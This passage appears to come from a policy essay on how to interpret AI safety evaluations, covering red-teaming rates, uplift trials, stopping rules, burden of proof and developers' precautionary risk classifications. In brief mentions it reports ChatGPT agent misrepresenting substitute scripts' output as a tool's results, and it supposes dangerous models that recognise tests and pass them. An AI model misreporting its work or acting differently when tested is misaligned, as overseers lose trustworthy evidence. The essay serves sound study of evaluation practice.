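For red-teaming, the paper's most useful idea is that a good attack method must distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones. If a campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, failing to break a model gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the model being acceptable. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5. Readers need both rates, so developers who report only how often their attacks succeed leave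 out necessary information. However, Kaur made these percentages up as an illustration, and the rate for acceptable models would be hard to measure because it requires models already known to be acceptable.

The prompts in real benchmarks come in families of close variations, so 520 prompts contain less information than 520 independent trials. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation between them, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent trials by Kaur's approximate correction. A clean run also bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent attackers' prompts.

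Many developers have not published enough data for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Similarly, a human uplift trial may find no significant difference between people who have an AI model and people who do not. This means that chance could easily explain whatever gap appeared, but a larger trial could still show a real difference between the groups.

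One example is the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

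The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did no better, but with only nine successes in total, a few lucky or unlucky participants could have reversed the result.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore miss a real doubling 64% of the time and a real tripling 27% of the time. If AI made no difference, the usual 5% false alarm rate means that the result would be non-significant about 95% of the time. A non-significant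 result is thus about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the odds, and about 3.5 times as likely as it is if AI triples them.

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that AI makes no important difference. They decide how large an increase would matter, then show that the whole range of plausible effects lies below it. The Hong trial instead had a superiority design, which tests whether one group does better than the other. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The analysis estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

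This result would establish equivalence if the largest tolerable increase were three times, but not if it were double or 1.5 times. Nobody set a limit in advance. A standard approximation suggests that a trial would need about 2,100 people, 14 times as many as took part, to have a good chance of showing that any increase on the core tasks is below 1.5 times.

Other measures also suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. According to the paper's summary, the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This describes the nine successes accurately, but it is too strong as a claim about what the models can do for novices in general, because the interval includes a substantial increase.

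Before the trial, a very large effect on novices was plausible, but the pooled analysis makes an effect above 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. This finding applies to models from mid-2025 and to people who had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### Floors and ceilings

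Capability tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that completes a task in a fair test can do that task, but one that fails may still succeed with more time, better software or a more skilful user.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity in which an early test result was far below what the model could do. In that test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws in one category. Other researchers then built better scaffolding around the same model, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them in several.

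Computing power can make as much difference as scaffolding. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens, the small units of text a model processes, that an agent could use on each task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours of human working time to about 14. Agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, so a low limit hides the abilities that matter most.

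In April 2026 the AI Security Institute said that Claude Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks, and that its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The model had solved only one of two simulated networks. The following month the institute reported that a newer version had solved both. A safety argument that relied on the April version's failure on the second network would have lasted only a few weeks, although the later result does not prove that the April version could have solved it.

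AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. AISI said that the models' capabilities probably exceed what it had shown, and that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

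A test shows the minimum a model can do only under the test's conditions, and some of AISI's conditions made the task easier. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Other conditions may have held the models back. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that larger budgets, better scaffolding or human guidance could have improved the results. AISI established that both models can take over this network from a position inside it when nobody is defending it. That is worrying, but as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out, it does not show that they could break into any well-defended company. The test also does not set an upper limit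 on what GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that failed every attempt, can do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, since nobody can tell whether testers have brought out everything it can do. This is right if an upper bound has to be certain, but less certain evidence can still be useful. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench, a healthcare test, levelled off within the usual computing budget. A flat curve makes it less likely that a larger budget would change the result, although better scaffolding or further training still might. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that for misuse, evaluators need to find only what human attackers could bring out, rather than everything the model can do.

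Developers can also score doubtful results cautiously. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) describes this as a choice about which error to prefer. Counting refusals as successes may overstate what the model can do, but it makes a low score better evidence of inability, because refusing cannot lower the score.

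### How the decision to stop can bias a test

A deadline weakens a test but doesn't necessarily bias it. If Alder's developer ran the tasks in random order but had time for only 25, the upper bound on Alder's success rate at tasks of this kind is about 11%, compared with 7% after all 40.

Repeating a test until the results look good makes the final result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 3% of prompts, and its developer will release it after 100 prompts in a row without a failure. The model has about a 5% chance of passing on the first try. If the developer finds a failure, makes a repair that fixes only that one prompt, and starts again, the model gets another 5% chance. Over five tries, its chance of passing at least once is 22%. A reader who sees only the final run would assume that the model had a 5% chance of passing. A repair that really lowers the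 failure rate would justify a new test, but the developer should still publish the earlier failures.

Testers can also stop too soon when a model keeps failing. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its testing software, describes how evaluators can skip further attempts at a task after consistent results. This saves a lot of computing power, but it can hide abilities that show up only occasionally. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts has a 77% chance of failing the first five, so a rule that stopped after five failures would usually record that the model cannot do the task. If the task is dangerous, one success in 20 may be more than enough for an attacker.

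The main defence is to fix the stopping rule before the test begins and base it on the precision of the estimate, not on whether the result is reassuring. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, optstop, that works this way and records the reason for every decision. The tool also requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success can be exactly what a safety test is meant to find. In AISI's trials, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. But those trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, so the savings may not carry over to a dangerous task that a model completes once in a thousand attempts.

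## Who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive

A test may leave a 3% chance that a model is dangerous, and someone still has to decide whether to release it. Courts have the same problem when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge cannot respond *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). Legal systems therefore have rules on who loses when the evidence is insufficient.

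### Two burdens and a standard

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The burden of persuasion, which is what most people mean by the term, determines which party loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a claim to count as proven. In English-speaking countries, civil courts usually accept a claim that is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

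The burden of persuasion can decide a case when the evidence is inconclusive, as it did in a dispute over a Maryland boy's schooling. The parents of Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate. The judge at the first hearing found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court finally held that the parents bore the burden. In the Court's opinion in *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor (2005) relied on the ordinary rule that whoever asks a court for relief must justify it.

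O'Connor expected the evidence to be evenly balanced in very few cases. That is reasonable when the standard is "more likely than not", because the burden then decides only near ties. Under a stricter standard, the burden decides many more cases. If a developer must show with 99% confidence that a model is safe, a model that is 90% likely to be safe stays off the market. If a regulator must instead show with 99% confidence that a model is dangerous, the same model goes on sale, and so does one that is 90% likely to be dangerous.

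When a safety test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the default rule. After such a test, the imaginary model Alder would be released under the rule "release unless shown dangerous" but withheld under "withhold unless shown safe". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes risk management schemes of both types. Some trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. *Safety Cases* cites a California bill of the stricter type, which would have required a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities".

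"Shown safe" means little until someone sets the standard of proof. Suppose everyone agrees before any testing that Alder has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If "shown safe" means "more likely safe than not", Alder meets the standard without being tested. If the regulator bears the burden instead, but has to show only a 1% chance of danger, it could block Alder. Putting the burden on the regulator sounds more lenient, but in this case it is much stricter.

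The standard of proof also doesn't determine who should have to produce the evidence. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) imagine that both sides have a reliable recording of whether the defendant was negligent. The defendant expects to lose if nobody shows it to the court. If the recording cleared him, he would show it, so his silence suggests that he was negligent, however high the standard of proof. Similarly, a developer's silence would count against a model if the developer had a cheap and reliable test and knew that the model would stay off the market without a result. Silence is much weaker evidence when developers can release a model without a result. For example, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 Chinese models, but their developers could release them without publishing anything.

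### A rule for releasing a model

The standard should depend on how bad each mistake would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the use of decision theory for this purpose to papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969. A simple version works for AI models too. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm of releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better choice only if

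*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) < *B*, so the developer should release the model only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%. In legal terms, the developer bears the burden of persuasion and must meet a 99% standard.

Suppose safe models always pass a certain test and dangerous models pass it half the time. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. Out of 1,000 models like Alder, 950 are safe and 50 are dangerous. All 950 safe models and 25 of the dangerous ones pass the first test, so 25 of the 975 models that pass, or 2.6%, are dangerous. The table shows what happens if Alder keeps passing.

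| Tests passed | Chance that Alder is dangerous | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.95*B* | 0.95*B* |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.54*B* | 0.97*B* |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.29*B* | 0.99*B* |
| 3 | 0.65% | 0.65*B* | 0.99*B* |

Alder needs three passes. A test that misses half of all dangerous models can be good enough after three rounds, but only if each round gives a dangerous model an independent chance of failing. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and pass it every time, the chance of danger stays at 2.6% no matter how often the developer repeats the test.

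The answer also depends heavily on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the harm were nine times the benefit, the threshold would be 10%, and the developer could release Alder untested. If it were 999 times the benefit, the threshold would be 0.1%, and Alder would need six passes. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely for a frontier model, but the rule still helps identify where people disagree, since two people who differ over a release may agree about the test and disagree about the harm.

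### Testing for longer

The developer can also postpone the decision and run another test, which can be worthwhile even when the model already meets the threshold. After three passes, releasing Alder has an expected cost of 0.65*B*. A fourth test would catch half of the remaining dangerous models and reduce that cost by about 0.32*B*, so the test is worth running if it and the delay together cost less than that reduction.

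If each test costs 5% of *B*, the best plan is to run up to six and release Alder if it passes them all. Including the tests, this plan has an expected cost of about 0.37*B*, compared with 0.77*B* for stopping after three and 0.95*B* for withholding Alder untested. If each test costs more than about a sixth of *B*, the developer should withhold Alder without testing it.

Short delays often lose little of a model's benefit by this measure. If Alder would be useful for a year and its benefits are spread evenly, a two-week delay loses about 4% of them. The developer's own loss could be much greater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But customers who switch to a competitor still have a model to use, so much of the company's loss is not a loss to society.

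### The argument for putting the burden on developers

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show regulators that the risks they create are below set limits. They point to nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety. The usual argument is that developers hold the information, create the risk and can afford the tests.

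Developers have better access to the information. They know which safety problems arose in training and how the model did on internal tests, and they disclose only some of this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 International Court of Justice case about French nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party causing a threat has most of the information about it. The paper adds that AI developers should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them. That may be a good aim, but before developers test a model, they have only the means to find out what threat it poses.

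In *Schaffer*, O'Connor considered the parents' most plausible argument to be a similar one, that the school district knew more than they did. She rejected it because the law already let parents see all the school's records on their child and obtain an independent evaluation, in some cases at public expense. A right of access to models and test records could likewise give an AI regulator the evidence without moving the burden of persuasion. Outside evaluators mostly lack such a right today.

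Hay and Spier would give the burden to the party with cheaper access to evidence, but they also consider how often each side would have to present that evidence. If only 5 models in 100 are dangerous, a regulator with the burden has to prove its case 5 times, while developers with the burden have to prove theirs 95 times. By this reasoning, putting the burden on developers saves money only if their cost per model is less than a nineteenth of the regulator's. However, Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence shows. A regulator doesn't know which 5 models are dangerous and would have to test all 100. Putting the burden on developers then saves money if they can test a model more cheaply than the regulator, which they usually can.

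The second premise, that developers create the risk, matters mainly because many possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Suppose Alder's developer would receive the whole benefit of a release but bear only a tenth of the harm. For the company, the harm would be 9.9 times the benefit instead of 99 times, and the threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. The company would gain by releasing Alder without any tests. This is a good reason for someone else to set the threshold and judge whether the developer has met it.

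The ordinary legal default less clearly favours this arrangement. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo. A developer changes the status quo by releasing a powerful new model, but a regulator also changes it by forbidding something that was legal, so each can argue that the burden falls on the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. Large developers can therefore pay for much more testing than the government does, but they need not run the tests themselves. A fee on developers could pay for independent evaluators and reduce the conflict of interest that arises when developers test their own systems.

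Developers' access to information and ability to pay are strong reasons to make them produce evidence. Justifying a decision against them when that evidence remains inconclusive also requires the premise that releasing a dangerous model is much worse than withholding a safe one. This premise is very plausible for a model that might help to start a pandemic, but much less so for one that might give poor tax advice.

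### Objections to that burden

One objection is that nobody can prove a model safe. Lawyers call a demand for impossible evidence a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, and sometimes move the burden to the other side when it arises. Barnett and Thiergart give the objection some support. They say that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that no one has even a theoretical way to establish whether a system is truly aligned.

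A burden of proof doesn't have to require certainty, though. In the example above, Alder met the standard with a 0.65% chance of being dangerous. The objection becomes serious when the standard is very strict. Wasil and colleagues use 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons. If the same limit applied to the chance that Alder is dangerous, Alder would need 13 independent passes in a row. For risks that tests can't detect, "withhold unless shown safe" amounts to a ban until the science improves. Some people see this as a reason to reject the rule, but Barnett and Thiergart suggest that worrying results could justify restricting some kinds of AI development until developers can give more rigorous arguments for safety.

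Another objection is that delay leads to deaths and weakens defences. A model might speed up medical research or help defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. These benefits belong in *B*, and a larger *B* raises the threshold. If the benefit in the Alder example were twice as large, the threshold would be about 2%, and two passes would be enough. Halving the harm would have the same effect, and could be appropriate if attackers were likely to get the same help from a competitor's model.

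This objection is strongest when the choice is between full release and no release. A developer can often give a model to hospitals or software maintainers first and keep it from the general public. That preserves some of the benefit while reducing the risk, although leaks and misuse become more likely as more users gain access. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a duty to demonstrate safety could encourage such phased releases.

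Established companies may also gain from a burden that their smaller competitors can't afford. If a testing programme costs $5 million, it adds 1% to a $500 million development budget but 50% to a $10 million one. Developers who have to produce all the evidence would also have plenty of opportunity for "information capture", which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as companies gaining control over regulatory decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply.

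Limiting the duty to the most expensive or most capable models would protect many small companies, though a small company can also build a dangerous model. Independent testing would reduce the risk of capture. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the more optimistic prediction that developers will compete to write the best safety case. That could happen if customers can tell a good safety case from a bad one, which is difficult even for experts.

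### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a more general argument for caution under uncertainty. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on anyone whose activity might cause serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker form, which justifies restrictive measures but does not require them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form rules out every option, because precautions have risks too. Withholding a model could delay a medicine it would have helped discover. If a possible serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. People avoid this contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks. In the decision rule, ignoring the benefits of a release means setting *B* to zero, which makes the threshold zero, and no test could meet it.

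The weaker interpretation avoids the objection because it lets regulators weigh both kinds of risk, but it gives them little guidance on how. Another answer is to reserve the strong form for catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has defended such a principle. It fits some AI decisions well. A company that delays a release can still go ahead later if the model turns out to be safe, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. A release is easier to reverse when the company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

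Precaution may be most useful when people disagree about *p*. Suppose experts put Alder's initial chance of being dangerous between 0.5% and 5%. After one pass, their estimates range from 0.25% to 2.6%, on both sides of the 1% threshold. A cautious regulator would use the highest credible estimate and withhold the model. After three passes, even the highest estimate is below 1%, so the disagreement no longer affects the decision. This approach avoids Sunstein's objection as long as the regulator still counts the benefits, but it doesn't settle which estimates are credible.

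Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of risks from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. They are right that such numbers can look more precise than they are. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a person who releases it when the harm would be 99 times the benefit is acting as if the chance of danger were below 1%.

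### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice when they write rules for all models. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* called this the "evidence dilemma", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the term. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench bad rules. It also notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, so the evidence behind a law may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

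The report describes the two dangers evenly and makes no recommendation. Where the law lets companies release models without showing that they are safe, they continue to do so while the government gathers evidence. A government that waits has therefore chosen "release unless shown dangerous" for the time being. It may have good reasons, but it should defend that choice as it would any other. The danger of entrenching a bad rule is also real, and a law that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce that danger.

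### How demands for evidence can shift the burden

Casper and colleagues argue that demands for evidence can keep the evidence from appearing. They describe how Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, SB 1047, because it addressed future risks that nobody had observed. In legal terms, this objection places the burden of persuasion on those who want regulation. Their paper doesn't use the phrase "burden of proof", but it explains why supporters of regulation may be unable to meet this burden. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence and have little reason to publish results that would lead to stricter rules. They may even avoid writing down the dangers they notice, because the documents could later be used against them in court.

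Some of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the disastrous tenth. Nine clean launches are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. A regulator who required observed harm before acting would have had none to cite before the accident.

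They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can abuse calls for evidence, but not that a particular call is unreasonable. In one of the articles they criticise, Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for cheaper and more easily reversible measures.

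Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Process rules include registering frontier models with the government, commissioning independent risk assessments and reporting serious incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules, because the rules produce evidence. To the complaint that the rules are burdensome, they reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on their list. They accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but think a democratic society should be free to act on what it learns.

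This is a persuasive case for making developers produce evidence. It does not determine what should happen to a model whose tests are unfinished on its launch day, because keeping that model off the market is a substantive restriction. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to wait before imposing such restrictions.

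## How AI developers decide when they cannot rule a danger out

Developers set a default rule for inconclusive tests in their safety frameworks. In 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. If tests were inconclusive, Anthropic therefore had to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

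In a precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having crossed a danger threshold because its tests cannot rule that out. Companies use different labels for these thresholds. Anthropic moves the model from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) to ASL-3, and can still release it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. In biology, ASL-3 and High both concern models that could significantly help people with little or no specialist training to produce a weapon.

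### Claims that models lacked dangerous abilities

Until spring 2025, the leading developers mostly relied on the argument from inability, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety claims on his website AI Lab Watch, objected that their published results mostly did not support this argument. The companies often reported strong scores and then called the model safe, but rarely explained how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have changed it.

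One of Stein-Perlman's examples was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI said that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have earned them a High rating. It published four tests. As he read them, o3 was near the top of the scale on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the High threshold instead of just above it.

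In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, reported a lower figure for one of those results, o3's score on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The original score of 43% had beaten the median expert's 42%, but o3 fell below the expert after OpenAI did more to remove contaminated results. The lower score helps OpenAI's case on one test, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation.

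Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the model's scores with those of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors the model on at least one test, in virology, because the experts answered a harder version.

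Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests were bringing out too little of their models' ability. On one set of AI research tasks, an older Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not say why. Google DeepMind raised its own result on a similar test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts instead of one. If real users can try again, a low score from a single attempt is poor evidence that a model can't do a task.

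The best defence of the companies is that high scores on such tests don't prove much either. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) review eight companies' biology tests and argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk. They consider a good score highly ambiguous, because written questions don't test laboratory skill or access to equipment. So o3 may well have been unable to help a novice. But Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not shown this, and it could not rule the danger out with an ambiguous result.

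### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made its first precautionary classification in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's system card describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

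The table compares some of the results with the limits below which Anthropic would count a test as reassuring.

| Test | Reassuring result | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the weapon plan, relative to internet only | 2.8 times or less | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | below 50% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

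Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 on the weapon plans was under the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with such small groups. The card gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way for the scores of both the Opus 4 group and the group without Claude. If the two scores were at opposite ends of their margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Neither extreme is likely, but that range is much wider than the gap between 2.53 and 2.8.

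The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range from 0.8 to 4.4, which also includes 2.8. Its virology results were inconclusive too. Anthropic had decided that scores below 50% ruled the danger out, scores above 80% ruled it in, and scores in between called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored in between on both tasks. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the upper limit, and the company did not require ASL-3 protections for it. But its policy required showing that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which is much harder than showing that the results fall short of proving danger.

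Anthropic had other evidence for distinguishing the two models. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned both over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm. The decision on Sonnet 4 may have been right, but it depended more on expert opinion than on the numerical limits, and a reader of the card cannot tell how much weight each had.

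Ho and Berg found an oddity in Anthropic's limit for significant additional risk, which was a fivefold increase. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold increase would mean a score of 125%, and the card does not specify whether scores can exceed 100%. Ho and Berg still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the available tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

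The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. At the launch, it said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2 if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic's public wording matched its evidence, since it said that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 but had not determined that the model required it. In a later account, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team still calls the decision precautionary.

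### ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it decided to treat the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test, although all of them beat the average human score. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly but could not run a protein design tool. Instead, it wrote substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as the tool's results. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but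 they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Two of SecureBio's tests were of doubtful validity because the agent seems to have changed during them. It had previously searched and run code, but it began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. Those low scores were weak evidence about the model OpenAI was going to release.

OpenAI explained its decision by noting that each recent improvement looked minor, but a series of them could take a model across the threshold. This is a good reason not to judge a model only by comparing it with its predecessor. If a developer approves every model that is at most 10% better than the last, ten approvals in a row allow an improvement of about 160%. Anthropic's Opus 4 card warns of the same problem and calls it a "frog-boiling effect".

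Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. If those results could not rule out High for the agent, similar results could hardly have ruled it out for o3 three months earlier. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI treated o3, but it would not have justified leaving the agent without safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended that other developers follow OpenAI in classifying a model as High even without definitive evidence.

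The practice spread quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5* used almost the same wording at the model's release in August. Within about three months of his June criticism, Stein-Perlman counted four companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI, that said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took longer to reach this point in cybersecurity. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a system card for a programming model, placed the model below High but said that OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold in the near future. *GPT-5.2-Codex* also placed the next model below High. In February 2026, *GPT-5.3-Codex* announced the first launch that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The card says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule this out.

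Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the same precautionary decision as a finding. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune reported that OpenAI believed the model was capable enough to reach that level, although the same article quoted the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. Exaggerating danger is less harmful than exaggerating safety, but Altman's post still misreported what the tests had shown.

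The phrase "cannot rule out" also leaves unclear how much doubt OpenAI will accept. No test can rule out every possibility, so OpenAI must have accepted some doubt about GPT-5.2-Codex and judged the doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex to be too great.

The decision led OpenAI to increase monitoring and limit the most advanced cyber functions to users in a trusted access programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the first general-purpose model to receive the High safeguards.

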